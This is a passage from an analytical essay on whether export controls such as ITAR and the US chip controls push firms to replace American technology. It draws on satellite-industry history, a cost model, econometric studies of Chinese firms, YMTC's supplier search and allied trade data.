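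ESA and the German Aerospace Center used public money to fund a small communications satellite from OHB-System, a company in Bremen. The satellite was eventually to contain no ITAR parts. European, Japanese or South Korean replacements could cost substantially more than American parts, depending on the exchange rate, because American suppliers made many components in fairly large volumes at a low unit cost.

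ESA had its own reasons to pay. Even when the State Department approved an export, ESA could not open the component, which made it hard to check quality or investigate a failure in orbit. "With ITAR, it's the black-box theory," Jack Bosma, the head of ESA's quality department, told SpaceNews. ESA also wanted Europe to have its own space technology. American companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that ESA had directed European firms to find non-American sources. Their account may have been biased, since ESA sponsored their competitors, but ESA officials confirmed that the agency was gradually moving away from ITAR parts.

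The laboratory also counted new satellite platforms, the basic models that manufacturers adapt for each customer. European companies had introduced three in about five years and were developing a fourth, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. ITAR was only one possible cause. European governments invested directly in commercial satellite manufacturing, whereas the American government supported it indirectly, through military and civil programmes.

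### American chips in the Spacebus 4000

"ITAR-free" satellites could still contain American parts. Thales Alenia Space bought American components and relied on each supplier to certify which export rules applied to its parts. If the supplier certified a chip as commercial or "dual-use," the chip fell under the Commerce Department's more permissive rules, and Thales could still sell the satellite as unrestricted.

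Some of those certificates were wrong. In August 2013 Thales Alenia Space said in a statement, printed in full by SpaceNews, that some American suppliers had misclassified parts since about 2000. The company said it would no longer call any version of its Spacebus 4000 satellite "unrestricted". It added that the State Department had attributed any violations to the suppliers, not to Thales Alenia Space.

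On the same day, the State Department (2013) announced a settlement with one supplier, Aeroflex of Plainview, New York. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty, half of it suspended to offset approved spending on compliance. The department alleged 158 violations in its charging letter, which SpaceNews summarised. It said that Aeroflex shipped 100 radiation-hardened chips to France for the Spacebus 4000 between 2001 and 2003, and that they were later launched from China. According to the department, this had given China "a more reliable satellite capability". Aeroflex had disclosed nearly all of the violations itself but settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Law360's *Aeroflex Case Highlights Export Compliance Challenges* (2013).

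Thales Alenia Space must have known that these chips were American, since Aeroflex had customised them for its satellite, but it was mistaken about their legal status. Aeroflex had classified its products by following Commerce Department guidance, although only the State Department could decide whether ITAR applied. The State Department had ruled that one of Aeroflex's circuits was controlled, but Aeroflex failed to apply the same reasoning to similar products.

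Earlier in 2013, Thales Alenia Space had said that the State Department kept adding ordinary components to its list to block satellite sales to China, and ESA officials agreed. The company's August statement dropped this complaint. Thales Alenia Space had consulted the department about the matter and had an interest in staying on good terms with it, so the statement doesn't prove that the complaint was baseless. The boundary between the two sets of rules was hard to follow. When the State Department penalised Intersil, another American supplier, it acknowledged that some of the items in question would probably soon move to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction, SpaceNews reported.

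On either account, the satellites remained exposed to American control because they still contained American parts. Thales Alenia Space had used parts that it believed the strictest rules did not cover. Replacing every American part would have been a much larger and more expensive job.

### What American companies lost

The American share of the satellite market fell after 1999, but how much it fell depends on the measure. The Air Force Research Laboratory looked at revenue and launches. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a January 2006 essay in The Space Review, looked only at commercial satellite manufacturing.

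| American share of | Before the change | After the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
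| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) | The Space Review |

The revenue share was 41 percent if the later period ends in 2005, which is the figure that officials usually quote.

Some customers left American suppliers because of ITAR, according to The Space Review. No Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to American controls after 1999, and more than six Chinese orders went to European and Israeli suppliers. Arabsat ordered two satellites from Astrium, a European builder, instead of its usual supplier Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared delays. Telesat of Canada also ordered one from Astrium. But SpaceNews named only Thales Alenia Space and OHB as developers of ITAR-free satellites, so the Astrium satellites probably still contained some American parts. American component makers could therefore still make a sale when Lockheed Martin lost a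 contract.

BIS has twice surveyed the industry about these losses. For the 2007 study, it sent a mandatory questionnaire to 274 American space companies or business units, and 202 answered. They attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to ITAR licensing. The losses equaled about 1 percent of the industry's revenue but, by Hoffner's account, 17 percent of its foreign sales. The State Department had refused fewer than 1 percent of their applications, and the companies mostly blamed the time it took to get an answer. More than a third reported that ITAR-free products had affected them.

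The second survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), was much larger. In it, 3,780 American companies, universities and other organisations answered questions about the years 2009 to 2012, and 995 of them used the export control system for space products. Respondents chose from a list of eight possible harms, and 257 said the rules had encouraged foreign organisations to design out American products or avoid buying them. Hoffner's table of the results puts this at 22.5 percent, but 257 is about 7 percent of everyone who answered. The percentage seems to refer to the 995 exporters alone, but 22.5 percent of 995 is about 224, not 257.

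Even more respondents, 336, said they had themselves avoided exporting products covered by ITAR. Many found the rules too complicated for the size of the sale. One company turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it could not tell whether ITAR applied. The companies gave up these sales before any foreign buyer had to decide whether American parts were worth the trouble.

Respondents in 2014 estimated that they had lost between $988 million and $2 billion in sales over four years. The same organisations sold about $22 billion abroad in that period, according to figures BIS published separately, so the losses equalled 5 to 9 percent of their foreign sales. That is well below the 17 percent in the earlier survey. The two groups of respondents differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results show no sign that the problem was growing.

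Both surveys asked American sellers why foreign buyers had gone elsewhere. Sellers could report what customers told them, and one small company said that foreign contractors had asked it to leave ITAR equipment out of its bids. They were less able to judge whether a customer would have bought American without ITAR, or was using ITAR as a polite excuse for preferring a cheaper or local product. In the 2007 survey, the factor that companies most often wrote in to explain foreign competition was "Buy European/protectionism". The industry's trade association was also campaigning for looser rules, as Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012) shows. The surveys are good evidence that some American companies lost sales because of ITAR and that others stopped trying to export because of it, but the dollar totals are rough estimates by people who wanted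 the rules changed.

### Hoffner's objections

American companies took 69 percent of world satellite manufacturing revenue in 2013, according to Hoffner. This was a larger share than before 1999, even though ITAR still applied until November 2014. Most studies stop by 2008 and miss the recovery, which was under way by 2009. The recovery suggests that ITAR-free competitors did not permanently take the market.

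The figure is a poor guide to foreign customers' choices, though. It comes from the Satellite Industry Association, whose revenue series included government satellites when the Air Force Research Laboratory used it. The American government generally buys its military satellites from American companies, so a few expensive launches could raise the American share without any foreign customer coming back. Foreign sales are a better test, and they also support Hoffner. Respondents to the 2014 survey increased their sales outside the United States from $4.6 billion in 2009 to $6.8 billion in 2012, although these totals include services as well as hardware. Hoffner accepts that the American share might have been even higher without ITAR.

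He also questions the starting point of the usual comparison. Manufacturers' revenue appears in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so customers had ordered many of the satellites launched between 1996 and 1998 while ITAR still covered them. The 63 percent figure is therefore a doubtful measure of how American companies did without ITAR. But the earlier version of ITAR was milder in practice, because presidents waived the restrictions on Chinese launches. Comparing the two periods can still show the effect of closing off those launches.

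The same delay weakens The Space Review's claim that Alcatel was the main beneficiary of American policy. Alcatel's market share reportedly rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004, but its first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until April 2005. If the market shares count satellites at launch, as the revenue figures do, the ITAR-free line cannot explain the increase.

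The telecoms crash may also explain part of the fall in the American share. Iridium and Globalstar, which had ordered large constellations of satellites in low orbits, went bankrupt in 1999 and 2002, and Teledesic cancelled its own constellation. American companies had built most of these kinds of satellites, so their share would have fallen under any export rules once the orders ended. In the table's launch counts, the American share fell by 19 percentage points for all commercial communications satellites, but by only 10 points for those in geostationary orbit, which excludes the constellations. As a rough estimate, about half of the larger fall may therefore have had nothing to do with ITAR. The remaining 10 points could reflect ITAR, European subsidies, better European products or some mixture of these.

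Hoffner thinks foreign competition would have grown anyway. Europe and China were both developing their own navigation satellites for reasons that had little to do with American export rules, and he asks why Europe had not invested more in the 1980s if ITAR was the cause. This is a reasonable explanation for Europe's new satellite platforms, but less so for the star tracker, which was redesigned to remove American components.

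Hoffner also argues that hardly anyone was selling ITAR-free satellites by the time of the 2014 reform. Thales Alenia Space had dropped the line, and the Spacebus 4000 had never truly qualified as ITAR-free. He is right that these satellites were no longer much of a competitive threat. But Thales Alenia Space gave up the line because of its trouble with the State Department, so its withdrawal doesn't show that customers had lost interest. (Hoffner also says the company bought Alcatel in 2005, which confuses the purchase with that year's joint venture.)

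Together, the objections make a convincing case against the claim that ITAR-free satellites drove American companies out of the market. They are much weaker evidence that ITAR was harmless, and Hoffner himself says the cost of licensing held back the commercial market.

### The 2014 reform and the demand that remained

In a report to Congress, the Departments of Defense and State (2012) concluded that two types of satellite, and their related parts, contained no technology unique to American military industry and were not critical to national security. Congress then allowed the President to move them out of ITAR, and the main changes took effect in November 2014. Commercial communications satellites, less capable observation satellites and thousands of types of parts moved to the Commerce Department's control. Military satellites and 16 technologies stayed under ITAR.

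The reform let companies send most of the transferred items to 36 allied countries without a licence. It also reversed the see-through rule for satellites, so a satellite under Commerce Department rules now generally stays under them even if it contains an ITAR part.

The reform did not loosen the rules for China, because Congress had made a continued embargo a condition of it. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, said in 2016 that "no U.S.-origin content, regardless of significance" could go to China, even inside a foreign-made item, SpaceNews reported. European buyers faced fewer delays than before, but a company that wanted a Chinese launch still had the same reason to avoid American parts.

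Hoffner attributes the reform mainly to falling government spending on space and a growing commercial market, and says the embargo made it politically safe. He also reports that some congressional staff found ITAR-free satellites the most compelling argument for reform. Only a few of these satellites were sold, so they may have affected American policy more than American market share.

Demand for ITAR-free components continued after the reform. Mike Lawton, chief executive of Oxford Space Systems, a British start-up that makes antennas and booms that unfold in orbit, told SpaceNews in April 2016 that customers often asked about ITAR-free status in their first or second question. Some of them were well-known American companies. Lawton was promoting his own products, but ESA was also trying to build up European sources for satellite technologies it considered strategic, including large unfolding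 antennas.

Components were probably easier to keep free of American technology than complete satellites. An antenna maker can use a few materials and suppliers and show customers where everything came from. A satellite builder has to vouch for the origin of thousands of parts, and the builder of the Spacebus 4000 was wrong about some of them for more than ten years.

It is hard to say how much of this substitution ITAR caused. Alcatel wanted to sell satellites for launch from China, Arabsat and Telesat wanted to avoid delays, and ESA wanted to inspect the equipment it was responsible for. European governments also wanted their own space industry and would have paid for some of the substitution whatever the American rules were. ITAR gave them another reason, and the 2014 reform removed only part of it.

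## When do export controls lead firms to replace the controlled technology?

European satellite makers replaced some American parts and kept others, and much depended on what each replacement cost and who paid for it. Chipmakers and toolmakers face a similar choice, but their replacements cost far more.

### The firm's calculation

A firm gains by replacing a controlled input if the profit it expects to lose to a ban exceeds the cost of redesign plus the cost of any loss in quality:

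p × L × T > R + (Q × T)

In this inequality, p is the chance of a ban, L is the profit the firm would lose each year under a ban, and T is the number of years the firm expects to sell the product. R is the one-off cost of redesign, and Q is the yearly cost of using a worse substitute.

Suppose a European toolmaker uses an American component and earns $40 million a year from Chinese customers (the numbers are invented). It expects to sell the tool for ten years and sees a 30 percent chance that a ban will end those sales from the start. Its expected loss is 0.3 × $40 million × 10, or $120 million. Redesigning the tool to use a substitute costs $80 million, and because the substitute is slightly worse, it costs the firm another $2 million a year, or $20 million over the ten years. Replacing the component therefore saves the firm an expected $20 million. If the redesign costs $500 million instead,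 the total cost of replacement is $520 million. That is more than the $400 million the firm would lose if a ban were certain, so replacement would not be worthwhile however likely the ban was.

The gain in the cheaper case disappears if the chance of a ban is below 25 percent. It also disappears if the firm discounts future money at 5 percent a year, because the firm pays for the redesign now and gets the benefit over ten years. So two firms with nearly the same exposure could reasonably make opposite choices.

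Subsidies can reverse the result in the expensive case. If a government pays $420 million of the $500 million redesign, the firm's own costs fall to $100 million and it gains $20 million again. The country still spends $520 million to avoid an expected loss of $120 million. That makes sense only if the government thinks independence from American suppliers is worth at least another $400 million.

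A government can also pressure firms that keep buying foreign equipment. In Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war* (2021), a Chinese chip executive described a "mutual understanding" that new or expanded plants would buy at least 30 percent of their tools from local vendors. The rule was unpublished, but a plant that ignored it risked losing official support. For a state-backed company, that could matter more than having to use slightly worse machines.

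The inequality treats each firm separately, so it probably understates replacement when a threat hits a whole industry. Developing an etching machine is expensive, but the developer can sell it to many plants, and the first buyers find its faults before later ones buy it. A manager at one chipmaker told Nikkei Asia that Chinese plants used to avoid local machines because nobody wanted to risk production quality on them. When several plants start trying local machines at once, the redesign cost and the quality loss both fall for the next plant.

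### How much power a near-monopoly gives

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) adds governments to this choice. In its model, a dominant country threatens to withdraw its inputs unless foreign firms do what it asks. A firm agrees as long as it would lose less by agreeing than by going without the inputs, so the dominant country can demand more from firms with worse alternatives. Foreign governments anticipate this, and before the demands are made they can subsidise alternatives at home or restrict the use of the dominant country's products.

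In one model, a dominant country that overuses its economic power leads others to build substitutes. Each government ignores how its policy affects other countries, and together they give up too much of the benefit of sharing one large system. In the simplest version, which deals with financial services, every country cuts itself off completely. The dominant country would do better to commit in advance to limited demands, because other countries would then keep using its system and it would keep its power.

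The model fits American policy towards allies better than policy towards China. The dominant country in the model wants foreigners to keep buying and uses the threat of a cut-off to get concessions. BIS does something similar when it tells a Korean toolmaker to follow American rules or risk losing American parts. When the US government restricts advanced chips and tools for China, it usually wants the cut-off itself. It could promise allies that it will use its powers sparingly, but it can't promise China much restraint without giving up the control.

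Clayton and colleagues also show that power falls steeply when a near-monopoly loses a little of its share. They use a standard constant-elasticity cost function. Its elasticity, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers when relative prices change. If a supplier with a share s of buyers' spending disappears, the unit cost of the input rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (σ − 1))

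At an elasticity of 5, the exponent is one quarter. If a supplier with 95 percent of spending withdraws, the other suppliers account for the remaining 5 percent, so the cost rises by a factor of the fourth root of 20, or about 2.11, an increase of 111 percent. For a supplier with 85 percent, the factor is the fourth root of 6.67, or about 1.61, an increase of 61 percent. Losing ten percentage points of market share therefore cuts the cost increase the supplier could cause by nearly half. The table extends the calculation to smaller shares and to an input that is harder to replace.

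| Share of spending lost | Rise in unit cost, elasticity 5 | Rise in unit cost, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 111% | 1,900% |
| 85% | 61% | 567% |
| 75% | 41% | 300% |
| 50% | 19% | 100% |

Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 6 for trade in goods, which gives increases of 82 and 46 percent for the two largest shares. Advanced chipmaking tools probably have a much lower elasticity, at least for the first few years, because engineers tune a production line to particular machines. The formula gives an infinite cost at a share of 100 percent, which ASML has in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography; in practice, the buyer goes without the machine.

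The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve everyone at their current prices. That is plausible for a small country looking for another bank, but much less so for China, the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment. A rival with 15 percent of sales could not quickly supply all the plants that had relied on the suppliers with the other 85 percent, so the short-run damage would be larger than the table shows. Clayton and colleagues also estimated power across whole economies rather than in chipmaking, and found that the United States gets much of its power from finance.

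Still, a mediocre Chinese tool can weaken American leverage out of proportion to its small market share, which gives a government good reason to subsidise such a tool long before it is competitive.

### American parts in satellites and American tools in chip factories

ITAR restrictions depended on whether a satellite contained American parts, so a builder that actually removed them could launch from China even if its factory used American machines.

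The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can also apply to a chip because of how it was made, so a foreign designer that wanted to avoid the controls would need different design software and then a factory without American machines. Removing American parts from the chip would not be enough, and many chips contain no American parts anyway.

A wider rule therefore gives firms more reason to replace the controlled technology, but also makes replacing it more expensive. Suppose that widening the rule doubles the chance of a ban in the toolmaker example to 60 percent and raises the cost of redesign from $80 million to $500 million. The expected loss from a ban doubles to $240 million, but replacement now costs $520 million, so the firm would lose $280 million by replacing the technology.

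An allied exporter also gains little from partial replacement, because a single covered machine brings its products under the FDPR. A Chinese plant mainly wants to keep operating if the US government stops its supplies, so it benefits from each replacement, which leaves one fewer machine to stockpile, smuggle or keep running without the manufacturer's help. The FDPR therefore discourages partial replacement much more among allied exporters than among Chinese plants, which may partly explain why McGuire sees only China attempting to replace the whole chain.

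When export controls are narrow, firms can avoid them more cheaply than by replacing the controlled technology. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (CSIS, 2024) compares sales to China by the three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment with all exports of such equipment from the United States to China. The companies' sales rose from 1.1 times the exports in 2016 to 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024, as American companies increasingly supplied China from factories in other countries. Industry sources told Allen that much of this shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to shipments from the United States.

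These companies moved production, which was easier than redesigning a machine. More recently, Chinese customers have asked toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and to remove American citizens from the supply chain. Allen concludes that "half measures" bring most of the drawbacks of a strict policy, including foreign substitution, with few of the strategic benefits. The inequality supports him for allied exporters, because a rule that is cheap to escape gives them both a reason and a way to leave. But a very broad rule gives governments a reason to pay for replacements that no firm would buy on its own, a drawback that Allen plays down.

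### What Chinese firms did after the 2007 China rule

An older American control gives some of the most direct evidence on whether restrictions cause innovation. In June 2007 BIS began to require a licence for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. A draft had listed 77 groups of physical products. BIS dropped 18 after reviewing each group's military uses, the size of American exports and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere, and it controlled the other 59.

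*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled groups before 2007 with firms that had imported only goods from the 18 dropped groups. If the two sets of firms would otherwise have developed alike, any gap that opened after 2007 was due to the rule. The data run to 2013.

| Outcome | Change at affected firms, relative to comparison firms |
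|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

The affected firms' total imports of controlled goods fell by more than half, so purchases from other countries did not make up for the lost American goods. The firms did more research. They also applied for 41.6 percent more patents in fields unrelated to the controlled goods, so they were probably doing more than copying the missing items. Some may have been designing around them or developing products that did not need them.

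Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods focused more narrowly. Their patent applications in related fields rose by 361 percent, but this was an increase of only about 0.07 applications per firm per year, from roughly 0.02. The estimate also warrants some caution because Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax invoices that start in 2014. A company that entered the business because of the rule, and patented heavily as it did so, would look like an existing supplier in the sample.

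Patent counts don't measure whether a new machine works, how many good chips it produces or whether anyone buys it. A firm can also file patents to please officials who reward them. Liu and colleagues partly address this by showing that granted patents rose as well, which makes simple copying a less likely explanation. But sales at the affected firms fell slightly, and they did not establish whether the extra research lasted or made firms more productive.

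They also repeated the analysis with a more closely matched set of firms. The increases in patents and inventors remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, so the 49.1 percent figure is less certain than the patent results.

Chinese industrial policy is another possible explanation. In 2006, a year before the rule, China adopted a science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and started large state projects to achieve it. The largest category of controlled goods was electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, while the dropped goods included many optical and surgical instruments, so a subsidy for electronics could have helped the affected firms more than the comparison firms. Liu and colleagues adjusted for local conditions, state ownership, market concentration, trade and tariffs, but none of these directly measures subsidies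 for particular technologies.

Even so, the increases began soon after the rule, and the two groups did not diverge earlier in the patent data. Losing American goods probably led Chinese firms to do more research. How often that research produced an adequate replacement remains unknown.

### What happens to companies on the Entity List

Studies of companies on the BIS Entity List reach different conclusions. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched 182 listed Chinese firms to patent records. After listing, these firms applied for fewer patents, and other inventors cited them less. The decline came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors, and it was smaller among firms that already had many patents.

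*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing cut companies' revenue by 58 percent, assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent, but had no clear effect on solvency. A company that loses this much revenue has less to spend on redesign, even if redesign would benefit it. However, the paper also cites four recent studies that found more patents, higher research intensity or better innovation performance after listing.

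Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers counted patents. Cao and colleagues used only invention patents and adjusted for citations, while Liu and colleagues also counted utility patents, which generally protect smaller improvements. The studies also examined different controls. The 2007 rule cut off some products for many firms, while a listing targets one company and can deter research partners from working with it.

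The studies agree more about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents in the fields that supply technology to sanctioned ones, similar to the increase among Chinese suppliers after 2007. Replacement would be expected to start with suppliers, because a chip plant that loses access to an etching machine usually doesn't invent a new one itself, but becomes willing to buy from a company that might.

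### China's plans before the controls

In their volume on chipmaking tools, Whitney and colleagues argue that unilateral American controls "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American machines. They say that Chinese and third-country replacements will take revenue, and therefore research money, from American companies. Two American toolmakers funded the work, and some of its evidence, such as companies' statements that their sales in China would have grown faster without the controls, is hard to check.

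The series is less uniform than its title suggests. Its third volume, on design software, considers workforce shortages and enforcement problems more serious threats to American economic security than design-out. William Reinsch, who worked on the whole series, wrote in the CSIS column *Designing Out U.S. Technology* that the controls had not changed China's policy, though they had "no doubt accelerated" its efforts. He wrote that whether the controls would lead countries to design out American technology "remains more of a mystery".

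Allen, whose work the RAND Corporation supported, argues that critics of the controls have the order of events wrong, because China's effort to replace foreign chip technology came first. The 2006 plan came twelve years before the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE, a cutoff he treats as the start of modern chip controls. A 2015 Chinese roadmap then set targets for equipment. Chinese companies were to supply half the tools for making older, 90- to 32-nanometre chips by 2020. China was to make its own immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

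Allen adds that China came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without any American export controls to prompt it. He collected data on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Spending grew very quickly before and after the controls, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the controls had caused the boom, growth should have accelerated.

Allen suggests that the slowdown may have occurred because controls can increase the desire to replace American technology while reducing the ability to do so. The controls of 2018 to 2020 alarmed Chinese officials and companies but left Chinese toolmakers free to buy American components and hire American experts. The 2022 rules took much of that help away. Another possible reason he gives is that Chinese plants were stockpiling foreign machines, which temporarily reduced demand for local ones. He says the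 data are not enough to determine what caused the slowdown.

This history is convincing evidence that the controls did not create China's policy, but weaker evidence about whether they changed what Chinese plants bought. According to Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026), governments had urged Chinese companies to buy local for decades, with disappointing results. Subsidies from 2014 onwards had little effect on purchases of Chinese tools through 2021, because plants preferred better foreign ones. The prospect of losing access to foreign tools then gave plants their own reason to buy local.

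The later figures fit this account. Shivakumar and colleagues estimate that Chinese tools had 10 to 15 percent of the Chinese market before the controls tightened. In *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, Wang (2026) reports that Chinese tools rose from 25 percent of the tools installed in Chinese plants in 2024 to about 35 percent in 2025. The two sources may not measure the same thing. Much of the increase came after Allen wrote, so the slowdown he found may have been temporary.

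Public money and the threat of a ban probably both led Chinese chipmakers to replace American technology. Shivakumar and colleagues put public funding for China's chip industry at about $150 billion, which lowered the cost of replacement for years before many chipmakers were interested. The controls then raised the expected loss from staying with American suppliers. The two effects are hard to separate because the Chinese government also increased its support in response to the controls.

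The claim that lost Chinese sales would weaken American research has less support so far. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 American and allied chip companies since 2017 and found no substantial evidence of harm. But Chinese stockpiling may have delayed any harm. American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, and Allen thinks much of this was early buying by customers who expected tighter rules.

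Allen also argues that no change in American policy would now persuade China to stop. The inequality helps to explain why. In the toolmaker example, the firm replaces the American component if it sees more than a 25 percent chance of a ban. Once it has spent the $80 million, which it can't recover, its only reason to switch back is the $2 million a year it loses in quality. Even if switching back were free, it would do so only if the chance of a ban fell below 5 percent. A government that relaxes a control therefore has to convince foreign buyers that it won't reimpose it, and few Chinese buyers have reason to believe that of the United States. Shivakumar and colleagues report that when the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it "unless absolutely necessary".

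### YMTC's search for other suppliers

Yangtze Memory Technologies Corporation (YMTC), based in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and data centres. In 2019 it began looking for ways to do without American suppliers. Allen notes that no significant American control applied to the company at the time. It feared that one would, having just seen the United States act against ZTE and Huawei.

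Nikkei Asia reported that more than 800 people, including staff from YMTC's local suppliers, worked on the project full time for two years. They traced components through several levels of suppliers, down to the screws and bearings inside machines. YMTC gave each supplier a score for geopolitical risk. American parts scored worst, followed by Japanese, European and Chinese ones, and suppliers with risky parts had to propose alternatives. YMTC's engineers visited local toolmakers to verify the origins they had reported for their parts.

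YMTC denied the report, saying in a statement quoted in Pan's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC denies report* that it wanted to be part of the global supply chain and did not want to exclude partners from any region. Nikkei Asia relied on unnamed sources, and Allen's account is not independent confirmation because it draws on Nikkei's reporting. But YMTC had a motive to deny a campaign against American suppliers, since publicity could have brought on the controls it feared.

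The two accounts are partly compatible, because YMTC kept buying American machines throughout. Nikkei Asia's sources described the project as a "Plan B" meant to show YMTC which alternatives existed and let it run a line without American control. YMTC also stockpiled risky parts in a warehouse shared with other Chinese chipmakers.

Preparing in this way can be cheaper than replacing everything at once. Suppose the toolmaker in the example spends $20 million on finding and testing a substitute, and pays the other $60 million only if a ban comes. After a ban, it would also lose a year's profit of $40 million while it switched, and $18 million over the remaining nine years because of lower quality. With a 30 percent chance of a ban, the expected cost of this plan is about $55 million, compared with $100 million for replacing the component immediately and $120 million for doing nothing. A firm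 can therefore respond strongly to the threat of a control without buying less from America, and its response would not show up in sales figures.

In October 2022, when the United States restricted the tools and American workers that advanced Chinese plants could use, YMTC had spent three years preparing but was far from ready. Its review had found no immediate local replacement for high-end lenses, precision bearings, vacuum chambers, radio-frequency components and programmable chips. Che and Liu reported in *'De-Americanize'* (2023) that three American equipment suppliers almost immediately stopped deliveries and services to YMTC, some employees with American citizenship left, and the company's plans for a new factory fell into disarray.

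The Chinese government then changed the company's calculation. Its main chip investment fund, the Big Fund, put about $1.9 billion into YMTC in February 2023 to help it respond to the restrictions, according to CFO India (2023). The fund had been dormant because of waste and corruption, and the American restrictions led officials to revive it. In terms of the inequality, the control raised the expected loss from relying on America and also led the Chinese government to pay for the redesign.

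Chinese suppliers provide just over half of the equipment in YMTC's third factory, due to open in 2026, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. YMTC wants Chinese suppliers to provide at least 60 percent, and possibly 70 percent, of the machines in a fourth factory. It plans to start building that factory in 2027 but had not placed formal orders by early November 2026.

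These percentages overstate how close YMTC is to independence. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that the company's advanced memory still depends on foreign equipment. A plant needs machines for every step of chipmaking, so one with 70 percent Chinese equipment still cannot make chips without the other 30 percent. Seven years after YMTC began its search, the countries that supply the remaining machines can still stop the plant from expanding if those machines have no adequate Chinese substitute.

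## Have firms outside China and the United States moved away from American chip technology?

YMTC spent years looking for ways to do without American machines. There is much less evidence that chip and tool makers in Europe, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan have done the same. Allied toolmakers sold far more to China after the United States tightened its controls, but those sales do not by themselves show a move away from American technology, because a Dutch company can sell a Chinese plant a machine full of American parts. Removing those parts would be a separate decision with its own costs, as would government funding of domestic chip production.

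There is good evidence of higher sales by firms in allied countries, but little evidence that firms have redesigned products to avoid American chip technology. European governments seem to have funded domestic production mostly for reasons other than American export rules.

### Allied sales to China after the controls

The most detailed estimates come from *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It uses monthly export records from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. The records cover 17 customs codes for chipmaking equipment, 13 for chips and related components, and two for wafers. Four rounds of American controls between June 2020 and November 2023 affected 11 of the chip codes and five of the equipment codes. The study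 covers only rules that apply to every buyer in China, not the Entity List.

China was building many chip plants anyway, so comparing sales there before and after the controls would mislead. Bonnet and colleagues therefore compared the change in sales of controlled products to China with the change elsewhere, then compared that difference with the one for uncontrolled products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that European sales of a controlled tool rise by 80 percent in China and 20 percent elsewhere. Sales to China have then grown by a factor of 1.5 relative to sales elsewhere (1.8 / 1.2). If the same ratio for uncontrolled products is 1.2, the estimated effect of the controls is a 25 percent increase (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25).

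| Exporter | Change in equipment exports to China | Change in chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear change | −21.6% |
| All other exporters studied | +66.2% | No clear change |
| European Union | +139% | No clear change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| South Korea and Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

The American and Japanese chip figures are significant only at the 10 percent level. A second estimate for the United States, which excludes months without sales, is more precise and shows a larger fall of 36 percent. Both American falls are modest for a policy meant to block the best chips, probably because each customs code also includes many chips that never needed a licence. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that an export tax of about 4 percent would have caused the same 21.6 percent fall.

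The rise in equipment exports is much clearer, at about $11.45 billion a year above the average before the controls. But allowing for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products lowers the estimate from 66 percent to about 37 percent. The lower figure is probably safer, because China was subsidising new plants that needed this kind of machine.

Taiwan is the exception. Bonnet and colleagues attribute its losses to its close ties with the American chip industry, which make Taiwanese firms more likely to follow American rules. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, and a dispute with BIS would hurt it far more than losing a Chinese order. The South Korean result is less informative because the data stop in December 2023, a month after the last round of controls.

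### Backfill, stockpiling and the contents of the machines

Some of the extra equipment sales were backfill. The congressional investigation McGuire cites found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted Chinese buyers grew rapidly. This is more direct evidence of backfill than the trade data, because the investigation looked at individual customers.

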